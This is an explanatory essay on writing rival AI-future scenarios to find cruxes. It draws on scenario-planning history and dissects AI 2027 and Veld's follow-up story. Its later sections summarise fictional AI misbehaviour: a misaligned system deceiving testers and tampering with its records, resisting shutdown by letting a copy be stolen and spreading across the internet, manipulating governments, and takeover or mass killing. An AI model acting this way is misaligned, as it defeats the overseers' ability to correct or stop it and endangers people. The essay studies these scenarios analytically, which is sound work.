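# Writing rival scenarios of the AI future to find where people really disagree

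## What a crux is and how rival scenarios are meant to reveal one

Rival scenarios are detailed stories of the future that people with different expectations write and compare. Each story runs from the present through a chain of events to an outcome. In the debate about artificial intelligence, the disputed outcome is usually a catastrophe, such as AI systems escaping human control and killing most people or permanently taking power from them. Informed people's estimates of the odds can differ by a factor of ten or more. Some of these people write rival scenarios to find the few claims that account for most of the difference. They call these claims cruxes.

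Suppose two researchers, Ruth and Omar, have read the same papers and use the same AI systems. Ruth puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at about 20%, and Omar puts it at about 3%. Ruth cites the speed of progress, the weakness of current safety methods and the rivalry between the United States and China. Omar cites regulation, the slowness of hospitals and banks to adopt new technology, and the poor record of earlier predictions of doom. Neither can say which of these reasons their estimate depends on. Omar could convince Ruth that the rivalry with China is exaggerated, and she might still answer 20%.

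A crux is a claim that would substantially change a person's view of the larger question if they learned whether it was true. To test for one, the person asks whether they would change their mind if they learned that the claim was false. Ruth applies this test to the rivalry with China and finds that her estimate barely moves. Then she applies it to the claim that AI systems will take over AI research and make it run many times faster. If that were false, she thinks, people would have decades to fix the safety problems and her estimate would fall from 20% to about 1%, so the claim is a crux for her. The test can fail because it relies on self-knowledge. Someone may name a crux in good faith, see the evidence go against it, and discover that their original belief hasn't changed because it had other supports.

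### The double crux

A crux for Ruth does not help much if Omar is indifferent to it. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, developed a technique called "double crux" for finding a claim that would change both people's minds. *Double crux* (Sabien, 2017) presented it to readers of the online forum LessWrong.

The technique starts from a claim, A, that one person believes and the other rejects. They look for a second claim, B, about which they also disagree. B must be crucial to both people, meaning that the believer would give up A on learning that B is false, and the doubter would accept A on learning that B is true. In CFAR's example, A is the claim that middle school students should wear uniforms. B might be the claim that uniforms soften class distinctions, because rich and poor students find it harder to judge one another by their clothes.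 B is closer to something a researcher could check in schools. If B is still too vague, the pair look for a claim C that is crucial to B, then a D, until they reach a question that evidence could answer.

They can make progress without settling B. In the version of *Double Crux* that CFAR later put in its handbook, Sabien sets the goal as agreement on if-then statements: if uniforms prevent bullying, schools should have them, and if they do not, schools should not. Two people who agree on this may still disagree about uniforms, but they now know what evidence to look for.

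The definition is strict if taken literally. It requires that B would settle A for both people in both directions, but a belief about something as large as an AI catastrophe seldom depends on one claim. CFAR allows for looser cases, such as two people who each have about eight partial cruxes, any five of which would be enough to change that person's mind. It also counts a difference in confidence as a disagreement, as when one person thinks a claim is 60% likely and the other 90%. Sabien reports "preliminary success" with the technique but says it has had no formal study, so the evidence for it is mostly the experience of the people who teach and use it.

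### Cruxes in numbers

Ruth and Omar disagree about odds, so their cruxes are easier to handle as conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the chance of one event on the assumption that another event does, or does not, happen. Suppose they consider the claim that by 2035 AI systems will run AI research without human help and make it at least ten times faster. Both say that the chance of catastrophe is 40% if this speed-up happens and 1% if it does not. Ruth thinks the speed-up has a 50% chance of happening, and Omar gives it 5%. Each overall estimate is then an average of the two conditional ones, weighted by how likely the speed-up is:

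- Ruth: 0.50 × 40% + 0.50 × 1% = 20.5%
- Omar: 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 1% = 2.95%

All of their disagreement about catastrophe comes from their disagreement about the speed-up, which makes the speed-up a double crux. Both would put the chance of catastrophe at 40% if the speed-up happens and at 1% if 2035 passes without it.

Suppose instead that Omar would say 3% whether or not the speed-up happens, because he thinks that laws, customers and slow institutions would hold back even very capable systems. The speed-up is still a crux for Ruth, and learning about it has what forecasters call a high value of information for her, but it is not a crux for Omar. If it happened, she would go to 40% and he would stay at 3%, roughly doubling the gap. Evidence for a claim that is a crux for only one side can therefore widen the disagreement.

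### From lists of reasons to stories

In this example Ruth and Omar already knew which claim to ask about. Usually people do not, and a scenario can help them find it. CFAR suggests that when asking "why?" produces nothing useful, a person can try describing the future instead. Someone who cannot explain why uniforms seem like a good idea can describe the better school they expect uniforms to produce, then work back from that description to the causes it depends on.

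Ruth can do the same with her 20%. She writes down what she expects next year, then what follows from that, and some pages later a company lets an AI system design its own successor with hardly any human checks. Omar objects that no insurer would cover that and no board would approve it. Neither of them had listed corporate caution as a reason, and it may matter more than anything they did list. CFAR also advises people to look for their cruxes alone before hearing their partner's, so that the first speaker doesn't frame the disagreement for both, which is a reason to write the stories separately.

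One way to compare such stories is to write paired scenarios, which share all but one or two chosen assumptions. Both might begin in 2028 with AI systems writing nearly all the code at the leading companies. In one story the systems are also good at choosing experiments and progress speeds up every month, while in the other they choose badly and progress continues at its old pace.

A branching scenario is one story that splits at a stated point into two or more continuations. For example, a company learns that its best AI system has been deceiving the engineers who test it, and the story splits on whether the board keeps the system running or shuts it down.

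In adversarial scenario writing, people who hold opposing views, or agree to defend them, each describe how the future would go if their side were right. For example, Ruth and Omar both write about the years to 2040. Ruth's account ends with humans losing control, while Omar's ends with a richer world that a person from today would recognise. They then compare the accounts and look for the first event in either one that the other writer would refuse to include.

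A branch point is the event or assumption at which two stories diverge, and everything after it is conditional on it. In a pair of stories or a branching story, the writer chooses the branch point, which keeps the comparison simple but limits it to assumptions that someone already suspected were important. Opponents who write separately can discover by accident one that nobody suspected, but their stories will differ in dozens of places, most of them irrelevant.

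Unlike a forecast, which attaches a probability to a defined event (such as a 30% chance that a named law passes by the end of 2030), each of these scenarios follows one path in detail. Each added detail makes that exact path less likely. Eli Lifland, one of the writers of the scenario AI 2027, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that it is useful to work things out in detail and offer specific hypotheses, even when a particular one is unlikely. He and his colleagues aimed for the most plausible story they could write at that level of detail.

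A scenario is also more specific than an argument. A writer can argue that "capable systems will tend to seek power, so people will struggle to control them" without saying who is involved, when it happens or in what order. To turn that argument into a scenario, the writer has to name the system, date the struggle and explain why nobody shut the system down.

### Two documents of April 2025

Much of the discussion of rival AI futures focuses on two documents published two weeks apart in April 2025, only one of which is a scenario.

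*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses each generation of its AI systems to speed up research on the next. A Chinese competitor steals one of its models and stays a few months behind. By September 2027, 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4 are making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers tried to give it, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Researchers find worrying but inconclusive evidence of this, a whistleblower leaks their memo, and a committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The story splits into two endings at this decision. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests, the government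 and the military come to depend on Agent-5, and the American and Chinese systems agree on a common successor that kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, shuts Agent-4 down and builds systems whose reasoning people can read in plain English, which lets the researchers find and correct misaligned goals. The United States still races to build superintelligence and reaches it in 2028, but humans keep control of it, and a small committee holds great power.

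Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first. They began in the present, repeatedly asked what would happen next, and discarded the story and restarted many times. They then wrote the slowdown ending to show how humans might most plausibly stay in control from the same branch point, and they warn that it is not their policy recommendation. The endings therefore split at a choice they think important, the committee's vote, rather than where a sceptic would leave the story, which matters for anyone who reads the two endings as a map of the disagreement. Agent-4 and its hidden plans belong to both endings, and many sceptics would have objected well before September 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues invite such readers to write a scenario that branches off wherever they think the original first goes wrong, which in effect asks them for their cruxes.

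The other document is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet did, but over decades. Their main reason is that new methods change nothing until someone builds products from them and people and organisations reorganise around those products, and each of these stages can only happen so fast. They point out that electric dynamos barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign whole factories before electricity raised productivity. They expect people to keep control of AI through auditing, monitoring and fail-safes, and this oversight to make up a growing share of human work. They call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks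 they discuss, because a system that badly misread its instructions would fail in minor uses before anyone trusted it with major ones. They want governments to build resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks, and to avoid confining powerful AI to a few actors, which they think would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe this as the median outcome, but decline to put probabilities on it or turn it into a story. When the AI 2027 team pressed them to say what 2035 or 2045 would look like, they replied in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that "this kind of scenario forecasting is only a meaningful activity within their worldview". This is a serious objection to the whole method, because if one side thinks in dated events and the other in slow causes with many possible results, an invitation to write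 rival scenarios already favours the first side. Still, the essay makes some quite concrete claims that could prove wrong, without telling a story. One is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. The two groups have since debated several times and published a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

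### The hope and the worries

People who write scenarios hope that being concrete will expose assumptions they did not know they were making. On the website of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the writers report that writing a full scenario made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and sometimes changed their minds about how likely something was. But they are judging their own work, and they describe only what they learned from their own story. Their report does not show whether two opponents who write out their futures find cruxes that they would have missed by swapping lists of reasons, or whether they change their minds when someone settles one of those claims.

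One worry is that stories make each side more fixed in its views. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor already describe "entrenched camps" in the debate over AI safety, and they doubt that evidence will remove the camps' differences in worldview. Someone who has published a detailed future has a position to defend, and readers can adopt the story to show which side they are on. After people write or read a rival scenario, do they end up closer to the other side, further away, or where they started?

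The other worry is that a story can make writers and readers lose track of how probable its events are. A vivid sequence of events is easy to picture and so can seem likely, even though its detail makes it less likely. Ruth might finish her story and find that her estimate has risen from 20% to 35%, although she has learned nothing new about the world.

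## Choosing which futures to write

Ruth and Omar first have to decide which futures are worth writing about. Planners in governments and companies have faced the same decision for some seventy years and have a standard procedure for it. But they developed that procedure to test plans, and someone who wants to locate a disagreement has to choose scenarios differently.

In scenario planning, a group tests its plans against several contrasting futures, usually without assigning probabilities to those futures. Suppose a health ministry is planning for AI diagnosis. The planners first list the driving forces, meaning anything that could change how the future turns out. Their list includes population ageing, the price of computing, the reliability of AI diagnosis and patients' trust in it. They then rank each force by how much it matters to the ministry and how uncertain it is. Ageing matters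 a great deal but is predictable, so they include it in every scenario as background. The price of computing is hard to predict but would barely change the ministry's plans. Reliability and trust are both important and uncertain, which makes them the critical uncertainties.

The planners turn each critical uncertainty into an axis with opposite outcomes at its ends. For example, AI diagnosis could prove reliable or unreliable, and patients could trust it or avoid it, which gives four combinations. The planners then check each combination for consistency. If patients keep trusting a system that misdiagnoses them for ten years, the planners have to explain why. If they can't, they drop that future and write the other three.

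With more axes, most of the work is cutting combinations. Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies scenario planning to AI risk, describes a study of European competition law whose variables allowed 486 possible futures. A broader study by Kilian and colleagues had 14 variables, which allowed more than 15 million.

### From nuclear war to the price of oil

*Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) traces scenario planning to the 1950s, when the French government, the RAND Corporation and the US military began using it. Its best-known early practitioner, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, used scenarios to show the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes. According to *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014), Kahn insisted that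 these stories were hypothetical, so there was no use in assigning them probabilities.

*The Use of Scenarios* (Kahn and Wiener, 1967) argues that working through even a few arbitrarily chosen cases makes an analyst deal with details that are easy to avoid in abstract discussion. It warns against keeping to the most plausible futures, because much of real history would have looked implausible beforehand. It also concedes that scenarios may help little or not at all with the possibilities they leave out, which makes the choice of futures important, but it offers no procedure for choosing them.

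Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, knew Kahn's work and tried his method in France around 1970. Wack (1985) recalls in *Scenarios* that his team built four futures from two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce and whether France would open its oil market or keep favouring national companies. These futures led only to obvious and conflicting strategies. Another set of four, written in 1971 for the whole company, covered a wide range and each story was consistent, but Shell's top managers could not see what to do with it.

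Wack decided that his team had only combined uncertainties everyone already knew about, so the planners asked which parts of the future were already settled. He compared these to the effects of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, where anyone who knows the river can predict what will happen downstream within days. In the oil market, the planners found that countries with huge reserves, such as Saudi Arabia, could not usefully spend the income from pumping much more, while countries that needed the money, such as Indonesia, lacked the reserves. Since no country had both the oil and a reason to meet the growing demand, a sharp rise in prices was close to certain, though its timing was uncertain.

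Shell's managers believed the company could keep expanding as before. In 1972 Wack's team wrote that belief out as a story and listed what would have to happen for it to come true. Explorers would have to find enormous new reserves in every oil region at once, although Shell's staff gave each region only a 30% chance. The producing countries would have to run down their reserves to suit their customers. And no war or accident could interrupt supply, because there would be no spare capacity to make up the loss. The planners called this story the "three-miracles" scenario. Wack says the 1972 presentation got top managers' attention mainly because this scenario and the others presented with it undermined what they believed.

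This comes close to a search for cruxes, since it turns a vague expectation into a list of claims that anyone who holds it must defend. The evidence that it changed decisions is weaker than Shell's reputation suggests. It comes from Wack himself, who reports that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios in the following months. The oil embargo of October 1973 persuaded many of the rest.

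### Mont Fleur

In 1991 Adam Kahane, another Shell planner, led a scenario exercise in South Africa, which was trying to end white minority rule without a civil war. The economist Pieter le Roux had been asked to organise a conference on the country's economic future. Instead, he assembled 22 politicians, activists, academics, trade unionists and businesspeople, who held three workshops at the Mont Fleur conference centre near Stellenbosch between September 1991 and March 1992. Global Business Network's *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* (2019) reprints the group's 1992 newspaper supplement with an introduction about the project.

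The team began with 30 stories, including a revolution, right-wing revolts and a free-market utopia. They tested each for plausibility and internal consistency, which left nine, and then cut those to four. One early casualty had the Chinese Red Army helping to liberate the country. The four they kept differ in the answers to three questions, taken in order:

- **Ostrich:** the government and its opponents fail to negotiate a settlement, and the government remains unrepresentative.
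- **Lame Duck:** they reach a settlement, but the transition is slow and indecisive.
- **Icarus:** the transition is quick, but the new government spends more than the country can afford.
- **Flight of the Flamingos:** the transition is quick, policy is sustainable, and growth reaches most people.

Three yes-or-no questions could produce eight futures, but whether a transition is slow matters only if there is a settlement, so asking the questions in a chain produces four. Each of the first three stories shows some group's preferred policy failing. Ostrich was aimed at people in government and business who hoped to make a deal with only their allies. Icarus was a warning to the left, and the team that wrote it included several of the left's most influential economists.

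Supporters credit Mont Fleur with considerable influence on South Africa's transition. The introduction reports that President F. W. de Klerk responded with "I am not an Ostrich", that at least one party reconsidered its approach to the constitutional talks, and that the first elected government was unexpectedly careful with money. The Mail & Guardian, whose predecessor published the scenarios, later called such scenarios one of the keys to the country's successful transition.

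Little of this shows that the scenarios caused anything. The main account comes from the project itself. Dozens of other forums were bringing the same groups together at the time, and other scenario teams were touring the country. Galer (2004), in *Scenarios of change in South Africa*, reports that one team, backed by the financial companies Nedcor and Old Mutual, presented its work to more than 45,000 people. Ten years after the first free election, Galer still considered it an open question whether such projects had made a useful contribution, and he had not yet held the interviews he hoped would help answer it.

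Mont Fleur is also weaker evidence about opponents than its reputation implies. The team's text describes the group as left-of-centre, and the Inkatha Freedom Party, an important dissenter, took no part. According to the introduction, the process did not deal with the participants' differences. They looked for common ground and kept a story only if its supporters could persuade the others that it was plausible. A group looking for cruxes would want to search the 26 discarded stories for any that only some members found plausible.

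### Two current sets for AI

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* gives policymakers five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings. It organises them by whether automated research makes AI progress fast or progress stays gradual, and by whether a single dominant actor controls advanced AI or several compete.

The Centre for Future Generations has five futures, rather than the four that two axes with two outcomes each would give, because it used a longer procedure to select them. Its team listed 25 factors that could change major policy or investment decisions, then kept nine that seemed as causally independent of one another as possible. It dropped job losses, for example, because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. The team defined each remaining factor as something that either happens or does not, such as AI agents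 becoming able to make the whole of AI research at least three times faster. The nine factors have 2⁹, or 512, possible combinations.

The team can shorten the list of 512 combinations without reading them all. If it decides that two outcomes cannot occur together, it can remove the 128 combinations that contain both. The team removed futures in which the United States and China launch a full AI arms race without automated AI research, because it thought governments would not care enough to race in that case. It grouped the remaining combinations into about ten types of future and revised them with a panel of 20 experts. In response to the experts' comments, it split the Arms Race story into one that ends in open war and another that ends in a lasting standoff. The team considered giving each future a likelihood but decided against it.

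The UK Government Office for Science first wrote AI scenarios in 2023. It chose five critical uncertainties, and the extremes of these gave 32 combinations. Its staff tested every outcome against every other, which left 13 combinations, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The Office's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) contained no largely benign future, because it was meant to give policymakers difficult problems to work on.

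The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, replaces all five. The team separated job losses from the use of AI, which made six uncertainties: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. It also added a more hopeful future, Augmented Growth. All the stories leave out any action by the UK government, so that departments can test their own policies against them. Each story has a score from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. Three of the six are enough to show how the set is built:

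| Scenario | Capability | Security | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Take-Off | highest | weak | rushed |

In Take-Off, AI systems outperform experts at virtually every cognitive task, hide their goals and resist control. It is the only one of the five scenarios in which AI becomes that capable.

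### How a varied set can miss the dispute

Suppose Ruth and Omar use the 2026 British set to discuss whether people could control such systems. They need two futures with equally capable AI, one in which control works and one in which it fails, but the set includes only the second. If they compare Take-Off with Augmented Growth, they can't tell what they disagree about, because the two futures differ in capability, security and international cooperation. The earlier edition would have served them better because it had two futures at the top of the capability scale, with safety scores of 1 and 4.

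Narayanan and Kapoor describe a future in which AI is highly capable but adopted slowly. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that this could happen, but generally assumes that more capable systems will be used more, though one of the most capable futures in its 2023 set scored only 2 for use.

People also disagree about whether companies should publish the weights of powerful AI models, the numbers that let anyone run and modify them, because some fear that criminals would exploit them. The Centre for Future Generations included powerful open models only in scenarios where people misuse them on a large scale. It thought misuse was more relevant to policymakers and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, though it did not consider the alternative unlikely. That is a sensible choice for a government that needs to prepare for trouble, but it leaves people who favour publication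 without a scenario to defend.

Policymakers need axes that are important and uncertain, while people looking for cruxes need axes that help explain why they disagree. Suppose Ruth and Omar both think there is a 50% chance that one company will dominate AI by 2035, and both think this would roughly double the risk of catastrophe. Ruth puts that risk at 27% if one company dominates and 14% if not, while Omar puts it at 3.9% and 2%. This is an excellent axis for a policymaker. But Ruth's overall estimate is 20.5% and Omar's is 2.95%, a gap of about 17.5 points. Learning whether one company will dominate would either widen the gap to about 23 points or narrow it to about 12, and the average of those is the gap they started with. Ruth and Omar could learn a lot about monopoly from two scenarios that differ on this point, but they would not learn why they disagree.

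### Choosing axes from stated disagreements

Convergence Analysis quotes a definition by the researcher Matthijs Maas that points to a better starting place. Maas calls the features of the world that determine which AI policies make sense "strategic parameters", and says that different views of them are the cruxes beneath rival approaches. People looking for cruxes can therefore take their axes from what the disputants say and keep the rest of the planners' procedure:

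1. Each person lists, alone, the reasons for their estimate and rewrites each reason as a claim that someone could check by a stated date. "AI will speed up research" becomes "by 2035 AI will make AI research at least ten times faster without human help".
2. They exchange lists. For every claim on either list, each gives the chance that it is true, and their estimate of catastrophe if it is true and if it is false.
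3. They keep the claims that could account for much of the gap. Sometimes they agree that a claim is likely but not about what would follow. If Omar accepts the speed-up and still says 3%, whatever he is relying on to prevent the catastrophe, such as laws and cautious customers, becomes an axis too.
4. They check whether the claims are independent. If learning one would nearly settle another, they keep whichever comes earlier in the chain of causes.
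5. They combine the outcomes and discard a combination only if both of them think it impossible. If Ruth finds one plausible and Omar calls it absurd, they write it.
6. Each person picks the future closest to what they expect. If either cannot find one, an axis is missing.

The fifth step is the main difference from Mont Fleur, where the team dropped anything it could not agree was plausible. The argument for this procedure is based on reasoning, not a trial. In related work, Kilian and colleagues surveyed experts about each of their 14 variables and used a computer to find four clusters of forecasts. Convergence Analysis points out that such clusters predict the future only as well as the experts do. This limit matters less when studying a disagreement, because the clusters show which beliefs people tend to hold together, though not which of those beliefs leads to the conclusion.

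One disputed claim needs two stories, but two claims need four because the futures that the disputants expect usually differ on both. Ruth expects a research speed-up and weak institutions, while Omar expects no speed-up and strong institutions. If they write only those two futures, they cannot consider the claims separately. Neither expects research to speed up while institutions hold firm, but a story about that future shows whether Ruth would still be worried and whether Omar thinks his laws and customers could withstand the pressure.

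Beyond four scenarios, the burden on writers and readers grows quickly. Wack found that giving four futures the detail of Shell's normal plan would almost quadruple the work, and he later judged the six scenarios of 1972 "far too many". The Centre for Future Generations capped its set at ten endings so as not to overwhelm readers, but those are meant for browsing. Two opponents who mean to argue over every page can handle fewer. If they dispute three or more claims, they would do better to write a separate pair of stories for each of the most important ones.

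### Signs of a bad set

When three futures are arranged from slow to fast, readers are tempted to treat the middle one as the forecast and the others as its margins of error. The 2026 British scenarios fall into three such groups, in which AI progress slows, continues or takes off. AI systems are mostly secure in both of the middle group's stories, so a reader who treats that group as the forecast can avoid the argument about control. Using two outcomes on each axis, or four stories, removes the obvious middle.

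A set of scenarios can also include a straw man, a future that its supposed believers would not recognise. Wack's team wrote the three-miracles scenario so that managers would stop believing in it. That suited a planner who wanted to warn them, but opponents looking for cruxes need each side to write, or at least correct, its own future. Otherwise they may refuse to take part. Chermack and colleagues describe how planners at NASA's Johnson Space Center prepared scenarios that took commercial spaceflight seriously. At a retreat in 2006 the centre's leaders, many of whom thought commercial spaceflight unrealistic, rejected the scenarios and wrote replacements that fitted their existing assumptions. To guard against this kind of rejection, Wack included one future that matched what most managers already expected, though he thought such futures rarely came to pass.

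A related fault is to write a pair in which one future is plainly better. In the 1980s the mining company Anglo American presented two scenarios across South Africa, a "High Road" that led to growth approaching 10% a year and a "Low Road" that led to stagnation. Galer notes that the company was recommending the High Road as well as describing it. Audiences learn from such a pair which future to want, but neither scenario represents the view of someone who doubts that the High Road would produce that growth.

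The easiest fault to overlook is a pair of axes that always move together. In the Centre's Plateau, adoption is slow, but AI also hits a technical ceiling, agents fail at long tasks and investors lose interest. Progress in that story has levelled off by late 2026, which has not happened in reality. The Government Office for Science reports that the length of software task that leading systems complete about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. A reader could reasonably rule out Plateau and wrongly conclude that the case for slow adoption had failed too. Writers can catch this before they start by putting the planned stories in a table with a column for each axis. If two columns always rise and fall together, the writers need to add a story in which one is high and the other low.

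## Writing scenarios that differ in one or two assumptions

Once Ruth and Omar have chosen an assumption to test, they need two stories that differ on it and match on everything else. A writer who changes one assumption on page three can easily change a dozen more by page ten, and readers then can't tell which change produced the different ending. Six steps help to prevent this:

1. Fix a starting date and list the facts that hold on that date in both stories, such as which company leads, how far ahead it is and what its AI systems can do.
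2. Write the first story forward, a few months at a time. At the end of each period, go through everyone who matters to the story and ask what they would do next.
3. Mark the branch point, the first moment at which the chosen assumption makes a difference.
4. Write the assumption as one sentence, and under it the sentence that will replace it.
5. Put the first story away and write the second from the branch point, again by asking what happens next. Editing a copy of the first story is quicker, but it tends to preserve events that the new assumption would have prevented.
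6. List every difference between the stories after the branch point, and label each one as either a consequence of the changed sentence or a new assumption.

The last step takes judgement. Suppose the chosen assumption is that testers can tell when an AI system is hiding its mistakes. In Ruth's first story they can, so the company delays its release by six months. In her second story they can't, the company releases the system on time, and voters elect a president who dislikes regulation. The release date is a consequence of the chosen assumption. Ruth can check the election by moving it into the first story. It fits there just as well, so it is a new assumption. She can cut it, put it in both stories or write a separate pair about it. If she leaves it in only one story, Omar can reasonably blame the president for the disaster that follows, and they will learn nothing about testing from the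 pair.

### Writing AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 period by period and started over many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical research. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

Up to the end of 2026, the story mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, so an early error in the forecast grows with each generation. The team thought the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold about five times faster or slower than they wrote them. Once the story reaches October 2027, the writers are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than themselves, and they compare this to predicting the moves of a much stronger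 chess player.

Tabletop exercises helped the writers decide what each actor would do next. Each player takes a role, such as the US president or the head of an AI company. A facilitator describes the situation, the players choose their actions, and the facilitator works out the results and begins the next turn. A player in the role of the Chinese government will probably remember that it has its own plans, which a lone writer can forget.

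These exercises can also help writers label which events in a scenario are assumptions and which are consequences. RAND, the American research organisation, ran one called Robot Insurgency four times with different participants, who advised a fictional president about a massive cyberattack that the government was struggling to trace. If every group responds to the same opening in the same way, that response is probably a consequence of the situation, but if the groups respond differently, a writer who picks one response has added an assumption.

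The team added the more hopeful slowdown ending later, and it took several attempts. Both endings begin with the committee's vote on Agent-4, so the vote is the changed assumption and readers can treat what follows as its consequences. In the AI Futures Project's slowdown ending, the company locks the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, so they have to message one another in English. The company also brings in outside researchers.

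The researchers then isolate several older copies of Agent-4 and ask them the same questions about their earlier work. The copies can't coordinate a cover story, so they contradict one another, and the company gets the evidence it needs to shut Agent-4 down. The interrogation's success is a new assumption, because a committee can vote for an investigation that finds nothing. Another new assumption is that Agent-4 mostly keeps to its assigned tasks while people prepare to shut it down, even though it runs the company's cybersecurity and has secret plans of its own.

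### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, objected to this last assumption soon after publication. Agent-4 knows the techniques people use to detect misalignment, so it could predict when they would catch it. It could also read the company's network traffic. Wei Dai asked why it would let people lock the shared memory without fighting back.

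Daniel Kokotajlo called this a good objection and said he had considered it but decided not to change the story. In the exchange, which the AI Futures Project reprinted, he gave four possible explanations. Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but poor at office politics. The committee might decide in secret and lock the memory before Agent-4 found out. Trying to escape or hack its way out would be extremely risky. Finally, Agent-4 does get its way through persuasion in the race ending, so the objection may really be that the slowdown ending is implausible.

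In a follow-up comment in the LessWrong discussion of the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, a commenter points out that doing nothing is also risky for Agent-4 if there is a real chance that the committee will vote to slow down. The commenter also asks how engineers could plan, write and test the lock without alerting the system in charge of security.

AI 2027 presents the committee's vote as the event that decides whether humans keep control. Someone who thinks Agent-4 would act before the vote, or get around it afterwards, expects much the same outcome whichever way the committee votes, so the vote is not a crux for them. Kokotajlo's point about the race ending shows that the dispute is about whether people can still shut down such a system once it suspects that they will try. The team hadn't offered readers a choice on that question, but writing the slowdown ending forced them to take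 a position specific enough for a reader to challenge.

Another early critic, the AI safety researcher Max Harms, thought AI 2027 was too quick to assume a single leading American company instead of several close competitors. The AI Futures Project replied that most industries have a leader, and that when progress is very fast, even a lead of a few months becomes a large gap in capability.

### Veld's two changes

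Nine months later, a new scenario changed both assumptions that Wei Dai and Harms had questioned. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a story of about 6,000 words that Steven Veld wrote during a research training programme, with help from the AI 2027 team. OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind in AI 2027, but Veld gives it two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, that are one month behind. He also has Agent-4 resist being shut down. He calls these changes the scenario's two main "independent variables". He keeps the dates of AI 2027 because changing too many things at once would make the comparison hard to interpret. He adds that the story depends more on how fast AI improves once it automates research than on when that begins.

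In September 2027 Agent-4 thinks OpenBrain may catch it, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. The copy forms an alliance with China's leading AI system. After a whistleblower reveals the evidence against Agent-4, the US president orders Agent-4 and Elaris's system, Elara-3, to test each other. Agent-4 has already tampered with its own records, and the results are ambiguous, but the president has it shut down anyway. Agent-4 then spreads copies of itself across the internet and offers its services to dozens of governments, and more than a dozen accept. In late November Agent-4 and its Chinese ally estimate that they have only a 10% chance of a successful takeover. In December, with nuclear powers threatening war, they offer Elara-3 a deal, and the White House accepts it. Under the deal, humans keep the Earth and a quarter of the rest of the universe, and the two misaligned systems get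 everything else.

Veld admits to three smaller changes. Alignment is slightly easier than in AI 2027, the US government reacts somewhat more competently, and AI systems' powers of persuasion matter more. To see how much depends on these, a reader can label the main events:

| Event | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 lets hackers steal a copy | Consequence | It needs a way to survive a shutdown |
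| Elara-3 tests Agent-4 | Partly a consequence | Only a close rival would have a system good enough, but the president must also think of using it |
| Elara-3 is aligned | New assumption | Having more companies does not make any of their systems safe |
| The president shuts Agent-4 down on ambiguous evidence | New assumption | A less competent government might have waited |
| More than a dozen countries run Agent-4 | Partly a consequence | It has escaped, but it must also persuade them |
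| The AI systems make a deal | New assumption | Veld thinks a war was also plausible |

Veld says he chose the deal over the war largely because it was easier to model. That makes December 2027 another branch point, which affects the ending more than either of his main changes.

Among the smaller changes, easier alignment and a better government make the world safer, while more persuasive AI makes it more dangerous. Humans fare better in Veld's story than in the race ending, but nobody can tell how much of that is due to competition between companies and how much to Elara-3 being trustworthy. Veld's story also depends on manipulation by AI. The AI Futures Project had tried to keep AI 2027 from relying heavily on it, because the overall forecast did not need it. A reader who doubts that an AI system could win over a dozen governments might therefore accept AI 2027 and reject Veld's version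 for a reason unrelated to rival companies or shutdowns.

Even without the smaller changes, one new story can't separate the effects of the two main changes. The slowdown ending has a single leader and an Agent-4 that submits, while Veld's story has close rivals and an Agent-4 that resists. A full comparison needs two more stories, one with close rivals and an Agent-4 that submits, and one with a single leader and an Agent-4 that resists. The single-leader story would have no Elara-3 to expose Agent-4 or bargain for humanity, and it might well end as badly as the race ending. If so, resistance is much more dangerous when one company is far ahead, which Veld's scenario can't show by itself.

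The comparison is still useful for a narrower purpose. Wei Dai had asked why Agent-4 did nothing, and Veld describes something it could have done. A sceptic can now say which step would fail, perhaps because OpenBrain would notice the theft or because the Chinese company would refuse to run a stolen system it did not trust. Veld makes this easier by stating his changes at the start, including those that weaken his comparison.

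### Scenario scrutiny

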